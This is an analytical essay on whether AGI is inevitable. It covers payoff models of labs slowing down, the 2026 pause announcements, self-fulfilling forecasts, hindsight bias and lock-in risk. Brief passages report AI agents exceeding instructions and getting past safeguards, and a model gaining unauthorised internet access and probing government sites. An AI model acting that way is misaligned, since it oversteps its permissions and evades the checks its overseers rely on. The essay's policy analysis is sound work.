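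A defender of Amodei's argument could object that the labs' joint ability to prevent AGI is a very weak kind of power. Ten people in front of a locked safe have the same kind of power to open it, because they are able to press the right buttons in the right order, but it is no use to them if nobody knows the code. Unlike these people, the labs know which combination of choices would work, but they lack assurance that everyone will stick to it. If each of five labs is 90% likely to keep an agreement, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 59%. With ten labs it is 35%.

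### A game between two labs

A lab's willingness to slow down also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose two labs each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each result is for one lab, taking everything into account, including profits and the risk of disaster. The same numbers apply to the other lab, with the roles swapped.

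| This lab's choice | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, first version | 3 | 2 |
| Race, second version | 5 | 2 |

In the first version, a lab that expects its rival to slow down does best by slowing too, and a lab that expects its rival to race does best by racing. If the other lab slows with probability q, slowing is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing is therefore better only if q is above two thirds. Two labs that are each 60% sure that the other will slow will both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

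In the second version, racing alone is worth 5. The average value of racing becomes 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q, which is more than 4q for any q. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing dominates. Unlike the student who decides not to study, a lab can rely on dominance as long as its choice doesn't affect its rival's.

The difference between the payoffs of 3 and 5 depends partly on how dangerous the labs think AGI is. A lab has less reason to win the race if it expects to lose control of a system it built in a hurry. New evidence of danger could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each lab does better by slowing down if it trusts the others to do the same.

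Governments can also change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by penalising labs that race. Suppose the expected penalty is x. If x is more than 1, racing against a lab that slows is worth less than the 4 each lab gets when both slow, so neither gains by breaking an agreement. If x is more than 2, slowing is better whatever the other lab does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if regulators catch one offender in three, the fine has to be more than 6 to bring x above 2. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, describes a similar combination, in which labs act collectively while governments "shift incentives" and help with monitoring. But a government can only fine labs within its reach. If its penalty makes its own lab slow while a foreign rival goes on racing, its own lab gets 0 and the rival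 gets 5.

Labs that meet repeatedly have another way to keep an agreement. Each can slow down for as long as the other does, and race from then on if the other breaks the agreement. Let w be how much a lab values the next round relative to the present one. Slowing forever is worth 4/(1 − w), while cheating is worth 5 now and 2 in every later round, or 5 + 2w/(1 − w). Slowing is at least as good if w is one third or more. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, w has to be at least 0.58, so quicker detection makes the agreement easier to keep. The threat of retaliation doesn't work if a single round's head start is enough to win for good, because there is no later round in which to retaliate.

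### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said that he too would prefer a slower pace, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Their remarks fit a stag hunt just as well, because in both games each lab prefers a joint slowdown to a race. To know which game applies, we would need to know whether Hassabis would keep racing if he were sure that everyone else had slowed down.

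Over the summer, AI agents at several companies exceeded their instructions or got past their safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that labs might need to slow development as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026).

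On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for labs to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and one of the summer's incidents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He still thought that the pause some people proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

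- Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of three rival companies backed him within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

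Amodei's position changed less between January and September than it may seem. By January he had already suggested using part of a lead over authoritarian countries to proceed more cautiously, and in September he still said that pacing did not mean halting. But by then he treated a slowdown as urgent and wanted to seek the kind of international agreement he had thought unattainable.

Other executives disagreed. Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said every lab already had the incentive and ability to train its own models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought market forces were enough. If Zuckerberg is right, the payoff of 0 for slowing alone is too low, because a careful lab avoids lawsuits and keeps its customers. But his refusal to join also makes it harder for the others to trust that everyone will slow down.

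Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after another model gained internet access without permission. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. During the pause, the company also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

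On 30 November both companies published essays. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop better ones.

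In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, with proof of adequate safeguards before each major step. But the essay also describes building smarter AI as imperative. Limits that evolve may never stop anyone, and the education writer Downes (2026) thought the proposal amounted to "no limits".

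### How far a slowdown could go

These delays are short. OpenAI's autumn pause lasted less than two weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so Anthropic could lose its position by pausing that long. But a large sacrifice by one company may hardly affect when AGI arrives, since the other labs can continue in the meantime.

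The 14-day wait could matter more in the long run, because its effect grows as development speeds up. If a lab produces a new generation of models every four months, adding two weeks to each cycle slows it by about a tenth. If AI cut the cycle to two weeks, the same rule would halve the lab's speed. But this would happen only if Anthropic kept the rule when breaking it was most profitable.

Competition from China limits how long American labs can slow down on their own. Amodei wrote in September that if they slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Suppose the lead is nine months and American labs drop to half speed while Chinese labs carry on as before. The Chinese labs catch up after 18 months. By then the American labs have made the progress they would have made in nine months at full speed, so slowing down has gained them nine months. If they slowed by only a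 quarter, the lead would last twice as long, but the total gain would still be nine months.

Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. On that figure, American labs that slowed down alone could barely gain one year of the "extra year or two" he hopes for, and would have no lead left at the end. To gain more time, they would need tighter chip controls to widen the lead, or a slowdown in China as well. This estimate also assumes that Chinese labs would keep advancing at the same speed, but they would slow down too if they partly depend on copying American models. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back.

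There is little sign so far of a joint slowdown. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". President Trump and President Xi agreed that month to share information about the dangers of AI, but that is much easier than agreeing to give up an advantage, and Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Amodei thinks there are agreements of intermediate difficulty, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists in order. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a harder one still would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. But it would be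 much harder to check than the number of missile silos, which satellites could count.

Independent evaluators inside the labs are meant to solve this problem. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has promised to. If they can spot a broken commitment within weeks instead of months, labs have less to gain from cheating and less to fear from trusting one another. Amodei notes that bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. But supervisors have legal authority, while a lab that invited its evaluators can ask them to leave. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI also can't reassure anyone about a lab in Beijing, and they can reassure the Chinese government only if it trusts them.

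Many people also doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their statements would turn out to be a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI may also have had less to lose from a pause than it seemed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

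The two-lab game gives another reason not to rely on statements. Even in the stag hunt, a lab that has decided to race gets 3 if its rival slows and only 2 if its rival races. It would therefore call for a slowdown whatever it planned to do itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games of the same form in 1990. The endorsements of 12 September required very little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence about what the labs will do.

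Delays and transfers of staff are better evidence because a lab gives something up when it makes them. OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own safeguards, when governments and customers would have expected some response. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence against the view that competition never lets a leading lab slow down by itself, since by Amodei's account no incident forced it. The delay doesn't show that any lab would give up AGI, and Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

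A slowdown could succeed even if the labs' motives were selfish. If labs slow down because they fear lawsuits, harsh legislation or losing customers, racing has become less profitable, and an agreement is easier to keep while those fears last. The more serious worry is that labs will prefer a slowdown that barely constrains them, such as rules that mainly burden smaller rivals or limits that they can revise whenever they reach them.

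## How belief in inevitability affects what happens

In the two-lab stag hunt, each lab slows down only if it is confident enough that the other will too. So anyone who persuades the labs that AGI is coming regardless can make AGI more likely, even if the claim was false at first. Merton (1948) named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. The paper's main example is an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their savings, and by the next day the bank can't pay. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, don't affect its orbit.

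A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, must start out false and come true because people act on it. If AGI was going to arrive anyway, people who called it inevitable made a correct forecast. AGI arrives in both cases, so the prophet can always cite its arrival as proof, a result Merton called a "reign of error".

To tell the cases apart, we need to know what happens when people stop acting on the belief. Merton's example is American trade unions that excluded black workers for being strikebreakers. The exclusion left those workers with few jobs except replacing strikers. In industries where unions later admitted them, they almost entirely stopped breaking strikes, which suggests that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking.

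A forecast can also defeat itself. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have done so, since governments then worked to prevent what he described. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that Popper later called self-fulfilment the "Oedipus effect". In the myth, Laius abandons his infant son because of a prophecy that the boy will kill him. Oedipus therefore grows up not knowing his father, and when they quarrel on the road, he kills Laius, thinking he is a stranger.

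### When a public forecast can be correct

A published forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon proved this in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separately. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that such economic forecasts could not be correct. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the 1954 result. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. At least one correct forecast exists if outcomes stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

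This holds for probabilities because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If we raise the forecast smoothly from 0% to 100%, it must therefore be exactly right at some point.

Suppose that publishing a probability p for AGI by 2040 produces a true probability of 0.3 + 0.6p, because confident forecasts attract money and staff. A forecast is then correct only if p = 0.3 + 0.6p, which gives p = 75%. Someone who announces that AGI by 2040 is certain raises its probability to 90%. This forecast is too confident, but nine times out of ten AGI will arrive by 2040 and make it look correct.

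The table compares this encouraging reaction with two others. In the alarmed reaction, confident forecasts make governments intervene, and the true probability is 0.9 − 0.6p. In the S-shaped reaction, forecasts have the most influence when opinion is evenly divided, and the true probability is 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³).

| Published forecast | True probability, encouraging reaction | True probability, alarmed reaction | True probability, S-shaped reaction |
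|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| 15% | 39% | 81% | 15% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 56% | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| 75% | 75% | 45% | 78% |
| 85% | 81% | 39% | 85% |
| 100% | 90% | 30% | 90% |

If people react to a forecast with alarm, the only forecast that is still correct after it is announced is about 56%. Announcing that the outcome is certain lowers its probability to 30%, so a warning that works will usually look like a false alarm.

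With the S-shaped reaction, forecasts of about 15%, 50% and 85% would each be correct if published. The middle one is unstable. If someone publishes 60%, the true probability becomes 62%, and forecasters who keep correcting their estimates will drift up to 85%, while those who start at 40% will drift down to 15%. A forecaster who wants only to be accurate has no reason to prefer 15% to 85%, but AGI is much more likely to arrive if the forecast is 85%.

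In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecast can match what happens perfectly and still be as uninformative as possible. The 50% forecast, for example, is correct but no better than tossing a coin. Its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for the 15% and 85% forecasts. Perdomo concludes that accuracy is too narrow a goal for forecasters who influence events.

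The 1954 result fails if the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government bans AGI research whenever the published probability of AGI is 50% or more, and the true probability is 20% with the ban and 90% without it. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. Perdomo shows that forecasters can still match outcomes on average by choosing their forecasts at random. If they publish 49% about 42% of the time and 50% otherwise, forecasts and outcomes both average just under 50%. But each forecast is still wrong by at least 30 percentage points, and the first arrival of AGI is a single event, so there are no repeated outcomes to average.

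A correct forecast may also be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera points out that forecasters have to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If the true probability in the first example were 0.3 + 0.3p because people were more sceptical, the correct forecast would be 43% instead of 75%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

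The effect of a forecast also depends on who hears it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, from people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. A lab that races because it expects its rivals to race behaves like the depositors. A government that steps in only because it expects nobody else to stop AGI behaves like the drivers. An announcement that AGI is inevitable could therefore both speed up the labs and lead the government to restrain them.

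### How belief could speed up a race

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that belief in AGI's inevitability puts companies and states under great pressure to get there first. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They trace the idea of this pressure to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces leading to superhuman intelligence.

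Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, reasoned similarly before the First World War. In December 1912 he told the Kaiser that he considered war unavoidable, "and the sooner the better". He feared that Russia was growing stronger. Someone who is sure a war is coming has less reason to wait and may prefer to fight while the odds are good. Historians still disagree about how much this thinking contributed to the war that began in 1914.

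Whether such beliefs matter for AGI depends on which game the labs are playing. In the stag hunt, a lab will switch to racing if talk of inevitability cuts its confidence in its rival's restraint from 75% to 60%, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Fisher and Severini's argument is therefore strongest if the labs would prefer to slow down together.

The argument also conflates the belief that AGI is achievable and valuable with the belief that nobody can prevent it. A company needs only the first belief to invest in AGI. A lab might even be more eager to race if it thought governments would soon ban the work.

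Expectations can attract resources. The chip industry, for example, came to treat Gordon Moore's forecast of repeated doubling as a schedule. From the 1990s American chipmakers published a joint roadmap, so each supplier could prepare for the next step knowing that the others were doing the same. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI's promoters similarly keep investors interested by making promises about a distant future that nobody can check yet and presenting that future as unavoidable. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much less investors would have spent if the promoters had been more modest.

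### Inevitability in hearings and essays

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

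William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach concludes that such beliefs made senators unwilling to consider slowing AI down. Leach also sees a contradiction in companies calling AI unstoppable while warning that regulation could hold it back. But the two claims are compatible if regulation would hold back only American companies and the technology would advance elsewhere.

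The study shows that the idea was common in the hearings, but not that the senators got it from industry. They may have believed it already, or reached the same view by watching companies compete. Some of the coding also depends on interpretation. Leach counts Sam Altman's testimony as an example, while accepting that Altman never explicitly called AI inevitable. Blumenthal had doubts about a pause, but he still supported regulation. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced models.

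*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds that both present AGI as the next stage of human progress, which hides the decisions that companies and investors make. Altman, for example, sums up the history of the research as "deep learning worked". Since the two men run competing companies and have reasons to sound different, Barkett thinks the similarity reflects their position in the industry more than their personalities.

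The evidence is weaker for Amodei than for Altman. The passage that Barkett treats as the clearest statement of Amodei's view is about the spread of democracy and the rule of law, not the arrival of AGI. Amodei also wrote that humanity was heading there "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Even Altman, in his essay, describes the path to the future as paved with "human will" as well as computing power and energy, which suggests that people could withhold that will.

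Critics of the industry may also write as if the future were fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity
- the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological progress
- the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on AI's present harms to marginalised people

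They found determinism in all three, but they use the word broadly. The first group predicts catastrophe unless governments act, and the third expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. These are claims about what will happen without intervention, like a doctor's warning that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics. The first group also calls for an "off switch", which it would have no reason to do if it thought catastrophe was inevitable.

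All three studies analyse texts, so they can't show what the texts caused. Barkett says this about readers' reactions, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. To measure an effect, researchers could randomly assign people to read either a passage arguing that AGI is inevitable or a neutral passage, then compare how many in each group would sign a petition or give money to a campaign.

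Some critics focus on who benefits from the belief in inevitability. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that warnings about a coming superintelligence make the people building it look like indispensable guardians. That may explain why they keep saying it is coming, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### Public opinion about AI

Recent polls show strong demand for AI regulation, which we might not expect if belief in inevitability made people give up on it. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, in which 73% wanted robust regulation and 12% opposed it. In the same survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll from March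 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, so they have an interest in publicising such results.

People can also want to stop something they think is unstoppable. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* describes a poll of more than 1,700 readers in which 46% said that we must stop AI development now. Yet the article presents readers as believing that it's too late to stop it. The readers chose to take part, so we can infer little about the wider public from the percentage.

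These figures don't show whether people who think AI is inevitable support regulation less than others do. Even if those people do support it less, their belief might not be the cause, because people who like AI may be more inclined both to expect it and to oppose restrictions.

Pollsters would also have to define AI. An undated Morning Consult poll in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Americans think AI inevitable* found that 29% of respondents described AI as inevitable, but more than half knew little or nothing about it. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), executives at several frontier labs consider AI as inevitable as the rise of the internet. Avriel Epps, a researcher at the University of California, Riverside, told Axios that the underlying technology is here to stay, but that it need not become indispensable or replace people. Someone who agreed with Epps could say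 that AI is inevitable and still want strict limits on its use.

There is some evidence that the way people talk about AI affects fatalism. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) advises campaigners to distinguish AI clearly from human thinking, because this "reduces fatalism and fear", and to name the people and institutions that design and use AI systems. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the research behind this advice, which included survey experiments and interviews with 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. Public experience of AI has changed a great deal since then, and feeling less fatalistic in a survey is a much smaller step than joining a campaign.

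### Why past events look inevitable

People may believe that AGI is inevitable partly because earlier technologies look inevitable in hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Those who did not learn how it ended gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those who heard that the British had won judged from the account that this result had been about 57% likely, on average. Other groups heard that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in a stalemate, and they too gave higher probabilities to the ending they had heard. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism".

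It can be reasonable to raise your estimate of how likely an outcome was after learning that it happened. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be weighted to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 50%. If it lands heads, it is probably the 90% coin, and our best estimate of the chance it had of landing heads rises to 82%. The mistake is to think that we could have known this before the toss. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still gave it too high a probability.

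Experts on international politics are also open to this kind of influence. In 2001 Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow published experiments that asked such experts about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended without a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and a violent one had been as the crisis unfolded. Those who first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, such as local or wider fighting, with or without nuclear weapons, judged violence to have been more likely and to have remained possible for longer.

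Imagining alternatives can therefore counteract hindsight, but it can also make people overestimate those alternatives. Someone who gives peace a probability of 70% and then gives five kinds of war 10% each has assigned a total of 120%. A historian of technology may overestimate how likely the telephone was to succeed because they know it did, or underestimate it after imagining a dozen ways it could have failed.

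If a lab builds AGI in 2037, many people will probably remember it as inevitable. That memory will be poor evidence of what governments could have done in 2026.

### Experiments on belief in free will

Another worry is that people will behave worse if they think everything is determined. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler asked 30 students to read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. For half of them, the passage argued that free will is an illusion. The students then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. They were told that, because of a fault, it would display each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the argument against free will let the answer appear about 14 times on average, and the others about 10 times.

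Later researchers had trouble repeating this. The Reproducibility Project, a large effort to repeat published psychology experiments, failed to find the effect in 2015. In 2020 Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues reported five studies with about 2,500 participants in total and described their attempts as largely unsuccessful. They also found it hard to reliably change people's beliefs about free will in the first place.

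A meta-analysis by Oliver Genschow and colleagues, published online in 2022, combined 145 experiments. It included 95 unpublished ones, which matters because journals tend to prefer striking results. On average, the experiments weakened belief in free will by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, but the researchers found no evidence that this changed how people behaved or what else they thought.

Such beliefs could still affect behaviour. If shifting belief by one standard deviation changed behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations, shifting belief by 0.3 standard deviations would change behaviour by only 0.06. An experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A lifelong belief could also have a larger effect than a few minutes' reading.

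The experiments also tested doubt about free will, which is different from the belief that AGI is inevitable. A student who doubts free will may still think that revising for an exam will improve the result. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable doubts that efforts to prevent it will work, which is a more direct reason not to try. The failed replications should therefore reassure anyone who fears that teaching determinism will make people dishonest, but they provide little evidence about the effects of calling AGI inevitable.

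### Believing in control that doesn't exist

People can also overestimate what they control. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one they were given. When someone later offered to buy the tickets, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. Choosing a ticket did not change the odds. Some of the gap may reflect attachment to a ticket they liked, rather than a false belief about their chances.

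With AGI, this error could be as harmful as fatalism. Suppose a government can spend a budget on preventing AGI or on preparing for it. Prevention saves 100 if it works and nothing if it fails, while preparation always saves 30. Prevention is the better choice if its chance of success is more than 30%. A government that thinks the chance is 50% when it is really 10% will choose prevention and save 10 on average instead of 30, a loss of 20. A government that thinks it is 10% when it is really 50% will prepare and save 30 instead of an average of 50, also a loss of 20.

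However, confidence can sometimes create the control that people believe they have. If two labs wrongly think they have a reliable agreement to slow down, both may slow down, and the agreement then works. This is Merton's bank run in reverse, where depositors leave their money in the bank because they trust it. Confidence in a technical safeguard doesn't help in the same way. If a containment system has a flaw that lets an AI model reach the internet, the engineers' trust in the system won't remove the flaw and may make them less likely to look for it.

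## Extinction and permanent lock-in as the end of choice

People who misjudge how much they control can learn from the result, as long as they survive it and can still change course. Some outcomes would permanently end that freedom. Nick Bostrom called the danger of such outcomes "existential risk" in 2002. In *Existential Risk* (2013), he defined it as a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defined in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to us.

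The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy.

An existential catastrophe could also leave humanity alive. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* distinguishes "terminal" disasters from those that people can recover from or cope with. For a single person, death is terminal, but so is a life sentence in prison. Prisoners still make choices, such as what to read, but they can't choose to leave. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would put everyone in a similar position.

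Such a dictatorship would be a lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living in it can no longer change. A lock-in can also be good, such as a guarantee that slavery would never return.

### How AGI could make a regime permanent

No dictatorship has lasted forever. Dictators die, their successors disagree, officials change their minds, and rebels or foreign armies sometimes win. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. In outline:

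- Software doesn't age, and its owners can copy it exactly. A government could store AI systems that hold its aims and consult them about every new question.
- Loyal AI systems could do the work of police, soldiers and officials, so the government would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders.
- If the government ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign rivals.

They concluded that such institutions could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

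Copying errors need not prevent a very long lock-in. Suppose a government keeps nine copies of a file, and each binary digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted in any one copy between checks. If the government always restores the version that most copies contain, it loses a digit only when the same digit is corrupted in at least five copies between checks, which has a chance of about one in 80 million. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and a design flaw in all nine would escape notice. Perfectly preserved instructions could also lead to disaster in unforeseen circumstances. The argument makes a very long lock-in look technically possible, but it doesn't show that any government would manage one.

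In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a 2025 summary of a longer paper, the philosopher William MacAskill describes other routes to lock-in. They include a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings. In the full paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. Variance is the spread of possible outcomes, so he thinks this century will settle much of what is now undecided. He isn't confident that these events will happen, and the figure is his own judgement.

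A regime that is temporary at first can become permanent. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of entrenchment gives leaders the means to arrange a longer one. Suppose a world government has a 10% chance of falling in its first decade, and better surveillance halves that chance every decade. The chance that it never falls is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If the chance of falling stayed at 10% a decade, the government would have only a 35% chance of lasting a century and would almost certainly fall eventually.

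### Why people can't always correct course later

Most mistakes with technology can be corrected later, as people who urge caution are often told. Biologists tightened and then relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA as they learned more, and a country that subsidises the wrong kind of power station can build another kind.

The advice fails if people can reach an absorbing state, the mathematical term for a state that a system never leaves once it enters. Extinction is one, and a complete lock-in would be another. Suppose a civilisation makes one serious mistake every decade, and each has a 99% chance of being recoverable. Its chance of avoiding an unrecoverable mistake for a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Until it makes one, its record will look reassuring because it will have recovered from every earlier mistake.

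The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence of safety, just as a generation without human cloning is weak evidence that the bans will last. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been 46%. Historians look for better evidence in the occasions when war seemed close.

One of these occurred on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, called it the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said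 that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system, and that radar and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. We cannot know whether Soviet leaders would have waited for confirmation, with only minutes to decide and relations with Washington at their worst in years.

The other famous case occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree and only Vasili Arkhipov voted against firing. Orlov described a consultation, after which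 Savitsky decided to surface, and some other officers on the mission doubted that Savitsky had given the order. In Arkhipov's account, the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns nearby.

Even a nuclear war might not have been an absorbing state, since some people would probably have survived and could have rebuilt. Suppose that if Petrov had reported an attack, there was a 20% chance that his superiors would have believed him, a 20% chance that the leadership would have launched in response, and a 10% chance that the resulting war would have permanently destroyed humanity's potential. His report would then have carried a 0.4% chance of existential catastrophe. Few people would knowingly accept that risk for any ordinary benefit, and a civilisation that ran it once a decade would have about a one in three chance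 of destroying itself within a thousand years.

### Whether someone will build AGI eventually

People who accept that a ban could delay AGI often add that someone will build it eventually. This assumes that humanity won't first enter an absorbing state such as extinction, which would end research permanently.

Suppose that in each year without AGI there is a 5% chance that someone builds it and a 0.1% chance that humanity goes extinct first. One of these will eventually happen, and the chance that it is AGI is 5 / (5 + 0.1), or about 98%.

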